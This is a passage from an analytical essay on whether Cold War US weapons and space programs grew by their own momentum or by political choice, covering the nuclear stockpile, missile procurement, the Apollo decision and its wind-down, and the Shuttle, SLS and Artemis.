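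Hughes worked mainly on electric power, but the American nuclear stockpile is a good test of his idea. The weapons program had little momentum at first. Wellerstein notes that the wartime plants declined after 1945 and that the program languished until the late 1940s. According to declassified government figures, the country had 9 weapons in 1946 and 13 in 1947, a smaller increase than one would expect from an organization bent on its own growth.

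Then the Soviet Union tested a bomb and war broke out in Korea. Between October 1949 and January 1952, President Truman approved three large expansions of production. The new reactors and uranium plants took years to build, so most of their output came after the Korean War ended. The stockpile grew from 1,169 weapons in 1953 to 5,543 in 1957 and 18,638 in 1960. The growth of the late 1950s therefore owed a lot to emergency decisions by the previous president. It also had support at the time, because the Army, Navy and Air Force all wanted their own nuclear weapons and planners kept finding more targets.

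The US nuclear stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967 and had fallen 88%, to 3,748, by September 2023. President Johnson had cut the production of bomb material in 1964, despite lobbying from towns such as Richland. According to Sovacool and colleagues, Hughes thought that only something as massive as a war could disrupt momentum. Johnson's cut required only that the government think it had enough, though the steepest reductions did not come until the Cold War ended.

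Hughes was not a fatalist. In American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, he says technology has "a tremendous momentum" and mocks Henry Kissinger for expecting the armed services to change theirs overnight. But he also describes how British local governments kept out large regional power systems for years because they valued their independence. The councils acted before the networks were built, when refusing was still easy. Opponents of the nuclear stockpile could not act that early, because the government had built the first plants in secret.

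### Contracts for empty factories

Weapons makers need new orders when a production run ends. The political scientist James Kurth (1984), in *Why We Buy The Weapons We Do*, compared strategic, bureaucratic, democratic and economic explanations for the major weapons decisions of the Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon years. He added a "follow-on imperative", in which a company gets a new contract, often for a similar product, about the time its old one runs out. Under a "bail-out imperative", the government supports a weapons maker in financial trouble.

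Lockheed's factory in Georgia delivered its last C-141 transport planes in 1968, the year its much bigger C-5A first flew. The company had won the C-5A contract in 1965 by bidding well below Boeing. In 1968, according to the New York Review of Books, an Air Force cost analyst named Ernest Fitzgerald testified to Congress about cost overruns and technical flaws in the plane. The Pentagon abolished his job the next year, and he got it back only in 1973, after a legal battle. The overrun was about $2 billion. The Air Force cut its order from 115 planes to 81, which limited the total cost but made each plane more expensive. In 1971, when trouble with an airliner also threatened the company, Congress guaranteed $250 million in loans to keep it going, with the Senate approving the measure by one vote.

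The contract's timing makes this look like a captured program but doesn't prove that it was one. The Air Force may have wanted the C-5A anyway, because it could carry tanks and the C-141 could not. A company with an idle factory and an experienced workforce can also underbid its rivals, or may be desperate enough to bid low. Either kind of bid would produce the follow-on pattern without political influence.

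There is also a reasonable case for keeping a production line open, since restarting a closed one can cost billions, as Katzman (2008) points out in *C-17A, F-22A May Get Reprieves from Congress*. As work on the space shuttle and the Minuteman missile was ending, the head of US Strategic Command warned in Air & Space Forces Magazine that the country could lose its ability to make large solid rocket motors. If reopening a line costs three times as much as keeping it open for a year, then, ignoring interest, keeping it open makes sense only if the government will need it again within three years. But the manufacturer usually knows the most about these costs and has a strong incentive to exaggerate the danger of closing.

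Kurth acknowledged that his idea did not easily explain the decision to put several independently aimed warheads on one missile. He found strategic and bureaucratic explanations more plausible in that case, and concluded that no single theory covered the whole process. Governments also close production lines. In April 2009 the Pentagon announced that it would end the F-22 fighter, the C-17 transport and a planned bomber. The Mitchell Institute (2022) considered these decisions a major risk to the entire aircraft industry.

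### What Americans believed about the Soviet Union

In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission met under Oppenheimer's chairmanship to discuss a crash program for a hydrogen bomb. All eight members present opposed it, and six of them wrote that such a bomb "might become a weapon of genocide". Most of the commissioners agreed with them. On January 31, 1950, Truman met for seven minutes with the three officials he had asked to study the question. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and when they said yes, he told them to go ahead.

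Truman's advisers were right to fear that the Soviets were pursuing a hydrogen bomb, though they did not know that a team including Andrei Sakharov had been working on one since 1948. Sakharov later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or as stupidity. Because a rival really was racing, it is hard to describe Truman's decision to pursue the bomb as capture, even for someone who agrees with the scientists that it was wrong.

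The next events were closer to Winner's idea. Truman had approved a weapon that nobody knew how to make, and calculations in 1950 showed that the existing design would probably fail. Early in 1951 Edward Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that would work. Oppenheimer stopped opposing the program and later explained that the new design was "technically sweet". The moral argument of 1949 applied equally to the new design, but part of his objection had been that the old one made little technical sense. The first device exploded in November 1952 with a force of about 10 megatons, roughly 700 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

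The "missile gap" was a mistake. After Sputnik, an official panel, the Gaither committee, warned that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in missiles that could reach America. Intelligence agencies expected the Soviets to have several hundred by 1960 or 1961, and their leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories turned them out like sausages. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By September 1961 the official estimate had dropped to between 10 and 25 launchers. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans at the RAND Corporation, recalled that analysts had identified only four Soviet missiles, when the United States had about forty.

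*The Inherited Situation* describes how Kennedy's administration turned to conventional forces after finding no missile gap. It didn't cancel the missiles, however, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 54 Titans. Robert McNamara's Defense Department had limited the force to far fewer missiles than the Air Force wanted. McNamara still admitted that year that the country had more warheads than it needed. He explained that planners in 1961 couldn't be sure what the Soviet Union would do, so they had prepared for the force it could have built.

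A belief can therefore keep a program going after the evidence for it has collapsed, because officials can replace "they have hundreds" with "they could have hundreds", which is much harder to disprove. The worry had some basis, since the Soviet Union did overtake the United States in these missiles around 1970. The American lead had probably encouraged it to try. Winner called it "the perfect circle" when the defense systems of two continents can each justify their growth by the other's activities.

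The Air Force sped up Atlas in 1954, three years before Sputnik, so the missile gap scare affected how many missiles the United States bought and how quickly, but not whether it would build them.

### Eisenhower's two warnings

President Eisenhower had doubted the missile gap, partly because he had seen photographs from secret flights over the Soviet Union. He gave his farewell address on January 17, 1961, three days before Kennedy took office. The speech, reprinted in full in the National Archives' *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*, is more balanced than its most famous phrase suggests.

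Eisenhower began with the need for balance among national programs. He warned that in every crisis people are tempted to think "some spectacular and costly action" will solve everything, such as a huge increase in new weapons. Until the Second World War, he said, the United States had no permanent arms industry, because makers of plowshares could switch to swords when necessary. Now it had a vast one, with three and a half million people directly engaged in defense, and it spent more on military security each year than all its corporations earned in net income. He said the country needed this, but government had to guard against "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought, by the military-industrial complex".

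Eisenhower warned against "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought", which includes influence that nobody planned. A town that depends on a missile plant can distort defense policy even if everyone there is honest. Eisenhower's remedy was "an alert and knowledgeable citizenry", which is hard to have when the important facts are secret. He could not refute claims of a missile gap in detail, for example, without revealing how he knew they were wrong.

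Eisenhower's second warning was about science. Research had become expensive, and the government paid for a growing share of it, so a government contract could become "virtually a substitute for intellectual curiosity". He feared that federal money would dominate the nation's scholars and, conversely, that public policy could become "the captive of a scientific-technological elite". Herbert York, who had directed research at the Pentagon, later recalled that when he asked Eisenhower whom he had in mind, Eisenhower named Teller and Wernher von Braun. Both men were promoting large programs as well as advising on them. Mumford's idea of a scientific priesthood is similar, but he thought the problem was built into the system, while Eisenhower treated it as a risk that elected officials could manage.

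According to the National Archives, Eisenhower slowed the push for more defense spending and came to see the military-industrial complex as a necessary evil. Yet the nuclear stockpile grew from about 1,000 weapons to more than 18,000 while he was president. He relied on nuclear weapons partly because they were cheaper than soldiers.

### Military spending since the 1950s

If military spending had grown without limit, it would have taken up a growing share of the economy. The table shows federal spending on national defense as a rounded share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year.

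| Year | Share of GDP | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 3.5% | Demobilization after the Second World War |
| 1953 | 14% | Korean War |
| 1960 | 9% | Eisenhower's last full year in office |
| 1968 | 9% | Vietnam War |
| 1979 | 4.5% | After Vietnam |
| 1986 | 6% | Reagan's buildup |
| 1999 | 3% | After the Cold War |
| 2010 | 5% | Wars in Iraq and Afghanistan |
| 2024 | 3% | |
| 2026 | About 3% | Estimate |

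The 2026 figure is rough. Hartung and Semler report in *Profits of War* that new legislation has pushed annual military spending past $1 trillion, and the economy is now worth around $32 trillion. Part of the increase comes from $150 billion in extra defense funds that President Trump signed into law in July 2025.

The share spent on defense has risen in wars and confrontations and fallen afterward, which is hard to reconcile with a machine that grows for its own sake. Hot Air's *Trump, Ike, and the myth of the military-industrial complex* (2020) makes this argument, citing the deep cuts Congress made after Vietnam and again after the Cold War despite pleas from the Pentagon and its contractors.

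US military spending has risen since 1960 even though its share of the economy has fallen. The economy is about seven times as large, after inflation, so a third of the 1960 share now pays for more than twice as much. Whether that counts as growth depends on what the money is for. A rich country can afford more defense but does not automatically need more, and the Soviet Union no longer exists. However, soldiers' pay has to keep up with civilian wages, and China's armed forces have grown a great deal.

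The number of large contractors has fallen sharply. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Defense Industrial Base* counts 51 defense producers that merged into five, and only three companies now dominate munitions, down from 13 in 1990. Hot Air quotes a former Senate staff director who puts the starting number at 107, presumably because he used a broader definition. *The Myths of the Last Supper* (2025) questions the usual story that the Pentagon set off the mergers in 1993 by telling executives over dinner that it could not support them all.

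Hot Air takes the disappearance of so many firms as a sign that the military-industrial complex was never very powerful. That is reasonable for the firms that disappeared, but the survivors may be in a stronger position. In 1971 the Pentagon could have bought aircraft from several other companies if Lockheed had failed. Only three makers of fixed-wing military aircraft are left, down from eight in 1990, so the Pentagon would find it much harder to let one close, and each company knows this when it asks for its next contract.

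## Who decided: technocratic planning or political bargaining

The Pentagon and its few remaining aircraft makers depend on each other, which makes it hard to say who decides what the country builds. Writers on the Cold War have given two main answers. One is technocracy, which the historian Walter McDougall defined as a state funding and managing technological change for its own purposes. The other is pluralist bargaining, in which agencies, legislators, firms and voters compete and compromise, and none commands the rest. Mumford's idea of a megamachine under central command requires something like technocracy.

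### The case for planning from above

In *...the Heavens and the Earth* (1985), McDougall argued that governments had once reacted to new tools as they appeared, but that after Sputnik they took on the main responsibility for generating them. Reason's *The Wrong Road to Space* (1985), a review of the book, explains that "command technology", or centrally directed research, was already credited with the atomic bomb, radar, the ballistic missile and the electronic computer. The Soviet Union had publicly identified itself with technology and central planning, so its satellite looked like a victory for planning. In McDougall's account, Americans then adopted part of the Soviet system to compete with it.

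The timing supports him. Within a year of Sputnik, the United States had a civilian space agency, a military agency for advanced research, a presidential science adviser and a federal program to support science education. Federal spending on research and development rose by 131% over Eisenhower's last five years in office, although he distrusted crash programs. If a popular president and famous general couldn't restrain that spending, the cause probably extended beyond his administration.

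The claim about copying is weaker. In NASA's *Remembering the Space Age* (2008), Robert MacGregor points out that the Atomic Energy Commission had brought an entire technology under a civilian federal agency more than a decade before NASA existed. He argues that Congress largely debated NASA in terms it had learned from atomic energy. *James E. Webb, Technocracy, and the New Deal Roots* (2017) traces the management ideas of NASA's second administrator back to the 1930s. Sputnik probably sped up a change that Americans had already started.

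In *The Power Elite*, published a year before Sputnik, the sociologist C. Wright Mills (1956) argued that the heads of the big corporations, the armed services and the executive branch were in charge and shared an interest in a "permanent-war economy". In his view, they had similar backgrounds and often moved into top jobs in one another's institutions. One of his examples was Charles Wilson, who went from running General Motors to running the Defense Department. Mills thought that a man who had spent his life in the corporate world would still see the country's interests from a corporate point of view, even after selling his stock, but he didn't accuse such men of dishonesty. He also argued that Congress had sunk to the middle levels of power.

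The economist John Kenneth Galbraith placed the planners below the top executives. In *The New Industrial State* (1967), he argued that modern products take so long and cost so much to develop that large firms can't leave demand to the market. They have to plan, and the state helps by guaranteeing a buyer, especially for weapons. No executive understands enough to decide alone, so power passes to the "technostructure", the engineers, analysts and other specialists who contribute to group decisions. *Professor Galbraith and American Capitalism* (Miliband, 1968) quotes Galbraith's figures for defense contracts from 1950 to 1956, when a hundred firms received two-thirds of the total value and ten firms received one-third.

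Miliband, a Marxist, rejected Galbraith's idea of the technostructure. He argued that experts work out how to carry out policies chosen by the people at the top. In *Whatever happened to the New Industrial State?*, Skidelsky (1996) reports the criticism that Galbraith never explained how the plans of separate companies added up to one system. This is the bigger problem for anyone using Galbraith to support Mumford, because Lockheed and Boeing could both plan very well and still be competing for the same contract.

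The three accounts are hard to reconcile because McDougall identifies the planner as the state, Mills as a small circle at the top, and Galbraith as a large body of specialists. Mills's elite comes closest to the ruler of Mumford's megamachine, but Mills admitted that it was "frequently in some tension" and came together only at certain points and in crises.

### McDougall's second thoughts

McDougall later withdrew part of his thesis. He had called Sputnik a "saltation", an evolutionary leap like the one that brought animals from the sea onto land. By 1997 he thought that this was the wrong word and that the burst of space technology had been a short episode in the Cold War. In a new preface, which The Roots of Progress' *Technocracy and the Space Age* quotes, he wrote that the "planned invention of the future" had failed everywhere from Vietnam to the inner cities, and even in space, which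 had seemed ideal for it.

McDougall, in *A Melancholic Space Age Anniversary*, also doubted that the American government was a "streamlined technocracy". It had rival bureaucracies, frequent elections and constant staff turnover, and it depended on a fickle public.

McDougall also gave up a smaller claim. In 1955 a committee of scientists chose the Navy's satellite project, Vanguard, over an Army proposal based on a rocket that was further along. McDougall had speculated that the committee was following secret instructions, since Eisenhower wanted the first satellite to look harmless so that nobody would object when spy satellites followed. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Space Age That Never Arrived* (2007), he concedes that no evidence of such instructions has surfaced. The choice seems to have been an ordinary committee decision.

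Declassified documents support McDougall's view that Eisenhower secretly cared more about establishing the right to fly over other countries than about being first. Voters who thought they were watching a race couldn't know this, which supports Mills's argument. Plans can fail, so the space program's disappointments don't show that nobody was planning it.

### What Americans refused to do

In 1941 the political scientist Harold Lasswell warned of a "garrison state" run by specialists in violence. Friedberg's *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) asks why the Cold War didn't turn the United States into one. The threat of war usually lets a government raise taxes, draft soldiers, control industry and silence critics. Friedberg argues that Americans' old suspicion of state power, built into their institutions, limited all of this. Truman repeatedly asked Congress for universal military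 training, for example, and never got it. The government came to buy most of its weapons from private firms instead of making them in its own arsenals.

Domin (2002) finds the argument convincing in a review, but also mentions the country's favorable geography and relative lack of military threats. These might have kept the state smaller whatever Americans believed. The Alexander Hamilton Society's *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* contrasts the United States with the Soviet Union, which overinvested in military power until its system collapsed. Military spending was probably only one cause of the collapse, but most estimates put it at 15% or more of the Soviet economy in the 1980s, against about 6% in the United States.

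Friedberg's evidence is a serious problem for Mills, because taxes and conscription are not middle-level questions. Mills could reply that corporate executives never wanted high taxes or state-owned factories, so a military that relied on contractors suited them well. That reply explains the outcome on factories better than the outcome on military training, which the Army wanted and didn't get.

### Two missiles for one job

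Charles Wilson held the kind of position that Mills thought gave men power, but he could not merge two missile programs. In 1955 the Army proposed the Jupiter missile and the Air Force proposed Thor. Both were meant to carry a warhead about 1,500 miles, and they used nearly the same engine. According to *The Thor-Jupiter Controversy* (Armacost, 1999), both services wanted responsibility for missiles of this range, and the Air Force had gained control of both missiles by November 1956. The Army was now developing a weapon it could not use. The Navy, its partner on Jupiter, soon left to build Polaris.

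The Army kept working on Jupiter anyway. In August 1957, according to Time, Wilson ordered a committee of three to merge the missiles, probably by October. Its members were General Schriever, one of Wilson's assistants, and General John Medaris, who ran the Army's missile program. Then the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, Wilson retired, and Eisenhower sped up work on both missiles. The United States sent 60 Thors to Britain and 45 Jupiters to Italy and Turkey, and had withdrawn them all by the end of 1963.

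The rivalry had some benefit. The Army's engineers protected the warhead with a coating that burned away during reentry, and the Air Force later adopted the same method. But bargaining produced two missiles where a commander able to enforce his decisions would probably have chosen one, and neither service had any reason to say that the country needed fewer.

### How Polaris won support

The Navy's program had to survive in the same environment. Sapolsky describes four strategies that its sponsors used:

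- They presented Polaris as different from every other weapon, because an enemy could not easily find a submarine.
- They brought possible critics into the program.
- They moderated their short-term demands to keep long-term support.
- They built a reputation for modern management, largely through PERT.

Admiral Raborn thought his own job was to get the money and keep other people off his managers' backs.

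Many Navy officers feared that the Polaris missile program would take money from ships. The Air Force was also a threat to the program, because it wanted to put all strategic weapons, including the Navy's, under one command. In 1960 the secretary of defense compromised by creating a joint staff to plan the targets, while the Navy kept its submarines.

In comparing Polaris with a newer naval missile, the Niskanen Center repeats Sapolsky's warning that nobody knows how far the reasons for Polaris's success apply elsewhere. Clever politics alone was probably not enough. The Army lobbied hard for Jupiter and still lost control of it, and Polaris offered something no other missile did.

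### How Kennedy chose the Moon

NASA had the idea of a Moon landing before Kennedy did. Its planners were aiming for one in 1959, according to NASA historian Stephen Garber. In October 1960, the agency hired three aerospace firms to study a spacecraft called Apollo, as *Where No Man Has Gone Before* describes. Eisenhower's science advisers estimated that a landing would cost $26 billion to $38 billion, and he refused to commit to it.

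Kennedy had no clear space policy when he took office. According to Logsdon's *Planning for a Lunar Journey*, it was not even certain that NASA would keep a large program of its own. Kennedy did not appoint James Webb to run the agency until the end of January 1961. In March he gave Webb more money for rockets but put off a decision on the Apollo spacecraft.

Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth on April 12, 1961, and the American-backed invasion of Cuba failed a week later. On April 20 Kennedy asked Vice President Lyndon Johnson to find a space project that the United States could win. Kennedy suggested a laboratory in orbit, a trip around the Moon, an unmanned landing, or a crewed landing and return. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, later recalled that Kennedy would have preferred something more useful on Earth, such as desalinating seawater, if it had been equally impressive.

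Johnson consulted NASA, the Pentagon, Wernher von Braun and three businessmen, including George Brown, whose Texas construction company had long supported Johnson's career. In his reply of April 28, reprinted in *Exploring the Unknown*, Johnson named a crewed Moon landing by 1966 or 1967 as the first dramatic project in which the United States could beat the Soviet Union. Von Braun explained the reasoning in a letter the next day. The Soviet Union could already launch heavier loads, so it might well win a race to build a small laboratory. But a landing required a rocket about ten times as powerful as any the Soviets had, so both countries would have to develop a new one, which made the existing Soviet lead less important.

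On May 8 Webb and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara sent Kennedy a joint recommendation that also covered other work, including weather satellites. Kennedy approved it within days. According to American Spacecraft's *The NASA Position*, NASA had given 1967 as the target date, but Webb persuaded the White House to promise a landing by the end of the decade instead, to allow for problems. Kennedy announced the goal to Congress on May 25, 43 days after Gagarin's flight.

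Johnson had already sounded out leading senators from both parties. That summer, Congress approved nearly all the extra money with little debate. NASA's budget rose from under $1 billion in fiscal year 1961 to $5.1 billion in 1964.

Logsdon's first account of these events, published in 1970, had some gaps. He explains in GW Magazine that he interviewed nearly everyone involved except the most powerful. John and Robert Kennedy were dead, and Johnson and McNamara declined. Official documents released later filled in much of what was missing.

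### Where the money went

Between August and October 1961, NASA announced a larger launch site in Florida, a rocket factory in New Orleans, a spacecraft center in Houston and a test site in Mississippi. Houston was the home of Albert Thomas, who chaired the House subcommittee that handled NASA's budget. Two days before Kennedy's speech, Webb told Johnson that Thomas and George Brown were very interested in a role for Rice University. Rice then provided the land for the Houston center, and Brown's company helped design it. NASA's site team had ranked Houston second to Tampa, but Tampa dropped out when the Air Force decided to keep its base there.

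The contract for the Apollo spacecraft also raised suspicions. NASA's evaluation board gave the Martin company the highest score, but Webb and his two deputies chose North American Aviation. North American's experience building the X-15 rocket plane gave them a technical reason, so the choice is not clear evidence of favoritism.

These jobs and contracts can't fully explain why Congress agreed to Apollo, because Congress approved the first funding before NASA announced any of the new sites. Some members may already have been counting on the work, as Thomas apparently was. Spreading the work around the country better explains why support lasted.

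### Did bargaining change the goals?

Examples of political quarrels do not refute Mills, who thought that such quarrels mostly concerned secondary matters while a few people settled the big questions. The two readings differ on whether bargaining changed the goals or only decided who received the money.

Mills's account fits the choice of Apollo's goal fairly well. A small group made the decision in about a month. Many scientists doubted the value of sending people into space, but they had little influence. In November 1962 Webb told Kennedy that the country should aim for a leading position in space generally. Kennedy insisted the Moon landing came first and said he was "not that interested in space". Logsdon, quoted in American Spacecraft's *An Assessment of the Decision*, thinks the United States undercut Soviet space feats largely by announcing that it had joined the contest. Kennedy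 therefore got some of what he wanted years before the landing.

But Congress resisted when Kennedy tried to change the goal. In September 1963 he proposed a joint Moon expedition with the Soviet Union. Within weeks the House voted to forbid spending on one without Congress's consent.

Politicians also stopped programs that powerful institutions wanted. Eisenhower and Kennedy both cut back the B-70, a very fast bomber that the Air Force considered essential. In 1962 the House Armed Services Committee tried to order the administration to spend nearly $500 million on the bomber, but the committee's chairman backed down after a walk with Kennedy in the White House garden. The Air Force got two experimental planes. In 1971 Congress ended funding for a supersonic airliner, although President Nixon and Boeing wanted to continue the program.

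Bargaining could change a program's purpose without stopping it. In the same Foreign Policy Research Institute essay, McDougall says that planners originally chose an orbit that would let the International Space Station serve as a base for trips to the Moon and Mars. The Clinton administration wanted Russia to take part, partly to keep former Soviet rocket scientists safely employed. The partners therefore switched to an orbit that Russian spacecraft could reach, which spoiled the station as a base for exploration. The change later proved useful, because Russian craft kept the station running when the United States grounded its shuttles after the *Columbia* accident in 2003.

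Other decisions involved hardly any bargaining. Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb against the wishes of his scientific advisers and without prior public debate in Congress. These cases suggest that politicians find it easier to reject a project when there is no immediate scare or when an alternative exists. Missiles could replace the B-70, nobody needed a supersonic airliner for defense, and the Cold War was over when the space station changed orbit.

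No evidence could count against Mills if every defeat showed only that the matter was unimportant. A defender who said that the elite as a whole never really wanted the B-70 would be relying on this kind of reasoning.

### Growth without a commander

Mumford's image of a single machine does not fit this record well. The services, firms and legislators had their own purposes, and Wilson's order to merge two missiles failed. Kennedy's choice of the Moon is closer to a royal command, but he still needed Congress to pay for it.

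Even so, a system with no commander can expand. Suppose three states each want a project that costs 30, and the three split the cost of every project equally. Each project is worth 24 to its own state and nothing to the others, so each would lose a separate vote by two to one. But two of the states can agree to support each other's projects. Each then pays 20 and gets 24, while the third state pays 20 and gets nothing. The country has spent 60 on projects worth 48, although nobody was in charge. If the third state then gets a project too, each state pays 30 for something worth 24, and all three would have been better off with none.

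The result changes if the three states can spend only 30 between them. They then have to compete for one project, and each has a reason to point out the flaws in the others' projects. Something like this happened in 1949, when budgets were tight and Navy officers publicly attacked the Air Force's B-36 bomber. After Sputnik, money was easier to get, and both Thor and Jupiter went ahead. By limiting total spending, the resistance to taxes that Friedberg describes may therefore also have given rival services a reason to criticize each other's weapons.

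Pluralism therefore counts heavily against Mumford's claim about central command, but much less against his claim about self-expansion. It also fits his 1964 essay, in which the system has no visible king, better than his 1970 book, in which the president takes the king's place. Rivals can help restrain such a system, but they have much less reason to do so when there is enough money for all.

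## Why Apollo ended and what kept spaceflight going

NASA's spending peaked in 1966 and had fallen by more than a quarter by the time Apollo 11 put the first people on the Moon in 1969. The agency later canceled three planned landings. Apollo reached its goal and then shrank, which counts against Mumford's claim about self-expansion. But NASA survived, and in late 2026 it is assembling a rocket for Artemis, the program intended to return people to the Moon.

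### How the money and jobs ran down

These figures come from the government's historical budget tables. They show what NASA spent each fiscal year, which differs slightly from what Congress approved.

| Fiscal year | NASA spending | Share of federal spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | $4.2 billion | 3.5% |
| 1966 | $5.9 billion | 4.4% |
| 1968 | $4.7 billion | 2.7% |
| 1969 | $4.3 billion | 2.3% |
| 1970 | $3.8 billion | 1.9% |
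| 1973 | $3.3 billion | 1.3% |
| 1975 | $3.3 billion | 1.0% |

American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* gives a higher share, 5.3% for 1965, probably because the official budget then left out Social Security and other trust funds. Fiscal year 1969 ended on June 30, three weeks before the first landing.

Some of this decline would have happened anyway. Spending on a new spacecraft normally peaks before it flies, because development costs more than production and operations, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, which puts the total at $25.8 billion. The projects that officials refused to start are better evidence of weakening support. Logsdon (2014) explains in *Lessons from the Past*, a paper drawn from his book *After Apollo?*, that President Johnson approved none of NASA's proposals for the years after Apollo. NASA's *50 Years Ago* reports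 that on August 1, 1968, James Webb refused to buy the parts that took longest to make for any Saturn V beyond the 15 on order. This effectively closed the production line before the rocket had carried a crew.

Jobs fell even faster than funding. NASA's contractors employed 376,700 people on its programs in 1965, and the agency had about 36,000 employees of its own the next year. By January 1970 the combined total had fallen to about 190,000, and NASA expected it to fall by another 50,000.

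Most of the jobs lost were at contractors. At the launch center in Florida, the Apollo launch workforce fell by half between 1968 and mid-1970, but the number of civil servants dropped only from 2,920 to 2,880 in the last of those years. Apollo Explorer reports that the center's deputy director defended the use of contractors to a congressional committee. He said the civil service could not have handled the swing in Apollo employment, which had shot up to 300,000 and then fallen to 153,000 in 18 months. Using contractors made Apollo easier to shrink, although contractors are often blamed for keeping programs alive.

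### Three canceled landings

In September 1969 a group chaired by Vice President Spiro Agnew recommended that NASA aim for a landing on Mars by the end of the century. It estimated this would cost $54 billion to $78 billion in the 1970s alone. Even the chairman of the House space committee would not commit to a date for Mars, and Nixon rejected the plan.

NASA announced on January 4, 1970, that it had canceled Apollo 20 and assigned its rocket to Skylab, a small space station. On September 2, Thomas Paine, who had succeeded Webb, canceled two more missions, Apollo 15 and 19. He renumbered the remaining missions, so people usually call the canceled flights Apollo 18, 19 and 20.

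Paine blamed the budget, which Congress was about to set at roughly $3.27 billion, but he also said he wanted to preserve money for whatever came after Apollo. The Planetary Society's *How Richard Nixon Changed NASA* (2014) reports Logsdon's view that Paine agreed to give up the Saturn V to make room for a space shuttle and a station, and that NASA itself chose to drop the last two flights. If so, the agency's leaders helped end Apollo partly to protect NASA's future.

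Lunar scientists were furious at the decision to cancel two landings. The astronomer Thomas Gold compared it to buying a Rolls-Royce and leaving it in the garage to save on gas. The chemist Harold Urey called the $40 million in savings "chicken feed" next to the $25 billion already spent, as *Where No Man Has Gone Before* recounts. The low cost of the extra flights was a better argument for them than the $25 billion, which could not be recovered either way. Each would have cost $20 million, against an average of more than $4 billion for the six landings NASA completed.

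However, Time's *Waning Moon Program* put the savings from cancelling the two flights at $350 million or more. The lower figure probably covers only first-year operating costs. Neither figure accounts for the danger to the crews, which was hard to ignore five months after an explosion aboard Apollo 13 nearly killed three men.

Thirty-nine scientists wrote to the House space committee to protest the cuts. Its chairman replied that the scientists might have prevented them if they had spoken up as forcefully a year earlier.

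### What the polls showed

Apollo was less popular than people tend to remember. Launius (2003), in *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight*, found that the only time in the 1960s when a majority (53%) thought it was worth the cost was July 1969, the month of the first landing. Throughout the decade, between 45% and 60% of Americans said the government was spending too much on space. In the summer of 1965, a third wanted to cut the space budget and 16% wanted to increase it. By early 1969, those figures were 40% and 14%.

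Launius warns that answers about funding depend heavily on how the question is worded. His own figures are an example. He writes that about 80% of the public has supported the existing level of space funding since 1965, but at most 51% could have held that view in the summer 1965 poll.

These polls don't explain the timing of the cuts very well, because opinion was already lukewarm while Congress was raising NASA's budget. Kennedy proposed Apollo even though most Americans opposed spending that much, because he wanted to beat the Soviet Union. But in January 1970 Nixon told Paine that the polls favored cuts, and Logsdon argues that Nixon saw no foreign policy reason to overrule the public.

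### Why momentum was not enough

Kennedy had set Apollo a goal that anyone with a television could see NASA reach. Webb had wanted a broader goal, leadership in space, which nobody could have declared complete. After the last crew returned, NASA wrote in its budget proposal that "the planned objectives of the Apollo program have been accomplished" and asked for no more money for the program. Apollo ended even though its many workers and all its equipment had seemed to give it the momentum that Thomas Hughes described.

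The Soviet Union had also lost the race, and its Moon rocket kept failing. Clay Whitehead, a White House aide, complained that neither NASA nor anyone else had presented a "compelling reason to push space". The Vietnam War cost around $20 billion a year at its height, and cities and antipoverty programs needed money too. Newsweek wrote that, by comparison, spaceflight looked "like an embarrassing national self-indulgence".

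NASA also had no customer for more Moon flights. The Air Force bought Minuteman missiles in bulk, and those missiles needed crews, spare parts and eventually replacements. NASA ordered 15 Saturn Vs and launched 13. Military and commercial satellites could use smaller rockets, and lunar scientists could not pay for flights themselves.

### The Shuttle and the rocket made from it

Nixon approved the Space Shuttle on January 5, 1972, eleven months before the last Apollo crew landed on the Moon. George Low, then NASA's acting head, had argued in October 1970 that the Shuttle would keep astronauts flying "without a commitment to a major new manned mission goal". This appealed to Nixon, who did not want a trip to Mars or the blame for ending human spaceflight. McDougall later contrasted the Shuttle with Apollo, whose engineers had built what they needed to reach the Moon. He wrote that the Shuttle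 was "a matter of building a technology and going wherever it could take ...".

This is close to what Langdon Winner called reverse adaptation. As early as October 1971, the head of a panel advising the White House reported that most of its members doubted the Shuttle could succeed without a long-term commitment like the one behind Apollo. Logsdon thinks the Shuttle and the space station that followed became expensive "mortgages" on NASA's budget, leaving little for exploration. NASA had promised dozens of Shuttle flights a year, but it flew only nine in 1985, the busiest year.

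In 2010, with the Shuttle due to retire the next year, Congress ordered NASA to build a new heavy rocket, the Space Launch System (SLS), and to reuse Shuttle contracts, workers and hardware where practicable. The rocket has Shuttle engines and a longer version of the Shuttle's boosters. Boeing builds its core stage at the New Orleans factory that once made the Saturn V's first stage, and NASA tests its engines at the Mississippi site that Paine had mothballed in 1970. The Obama administration planned to use the rocket for a trip to an asteroid, and in 2017 the Trump administration changed the destination to the Moon. NASA's inspector general estimated in 2022 that each of the first four flights would cost $4.1 billion, including the Orion crew capsule and ground systems.

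The Space Launch System (SLS) is better evidence than anything in Apollo that a space program can be driven by its own momentum. Congress specified much of the hardware before the country had settled on a destination, and the rocket program continued after the first destination was dropped. There was also a practical case for reusing working engines and keeping the people who knew how to build them, but the price of each flight makes that case hard to defend.

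### Artemis in late 2026

NASA had planned to land astronauts on the Moon with Artemis III. In February 2026 it turned that mission into a test in Earth orbit and moved the landing to Artemis IV, in 2028 at the earliest, according to *What Comes Next for Artemis?* by CSIS, a Washington research institute. It also canceled a new upper stage and more powerful versions of the SLS rocket, and paused work on Gateway, a planned station near the Moon. The Space Review instead reports that NASA canceled Gateway and reassigned its first module to a nuclear-powered mission to Mars. It adds that the upper stage and its launch tower were years late and billions of dollars over budget.

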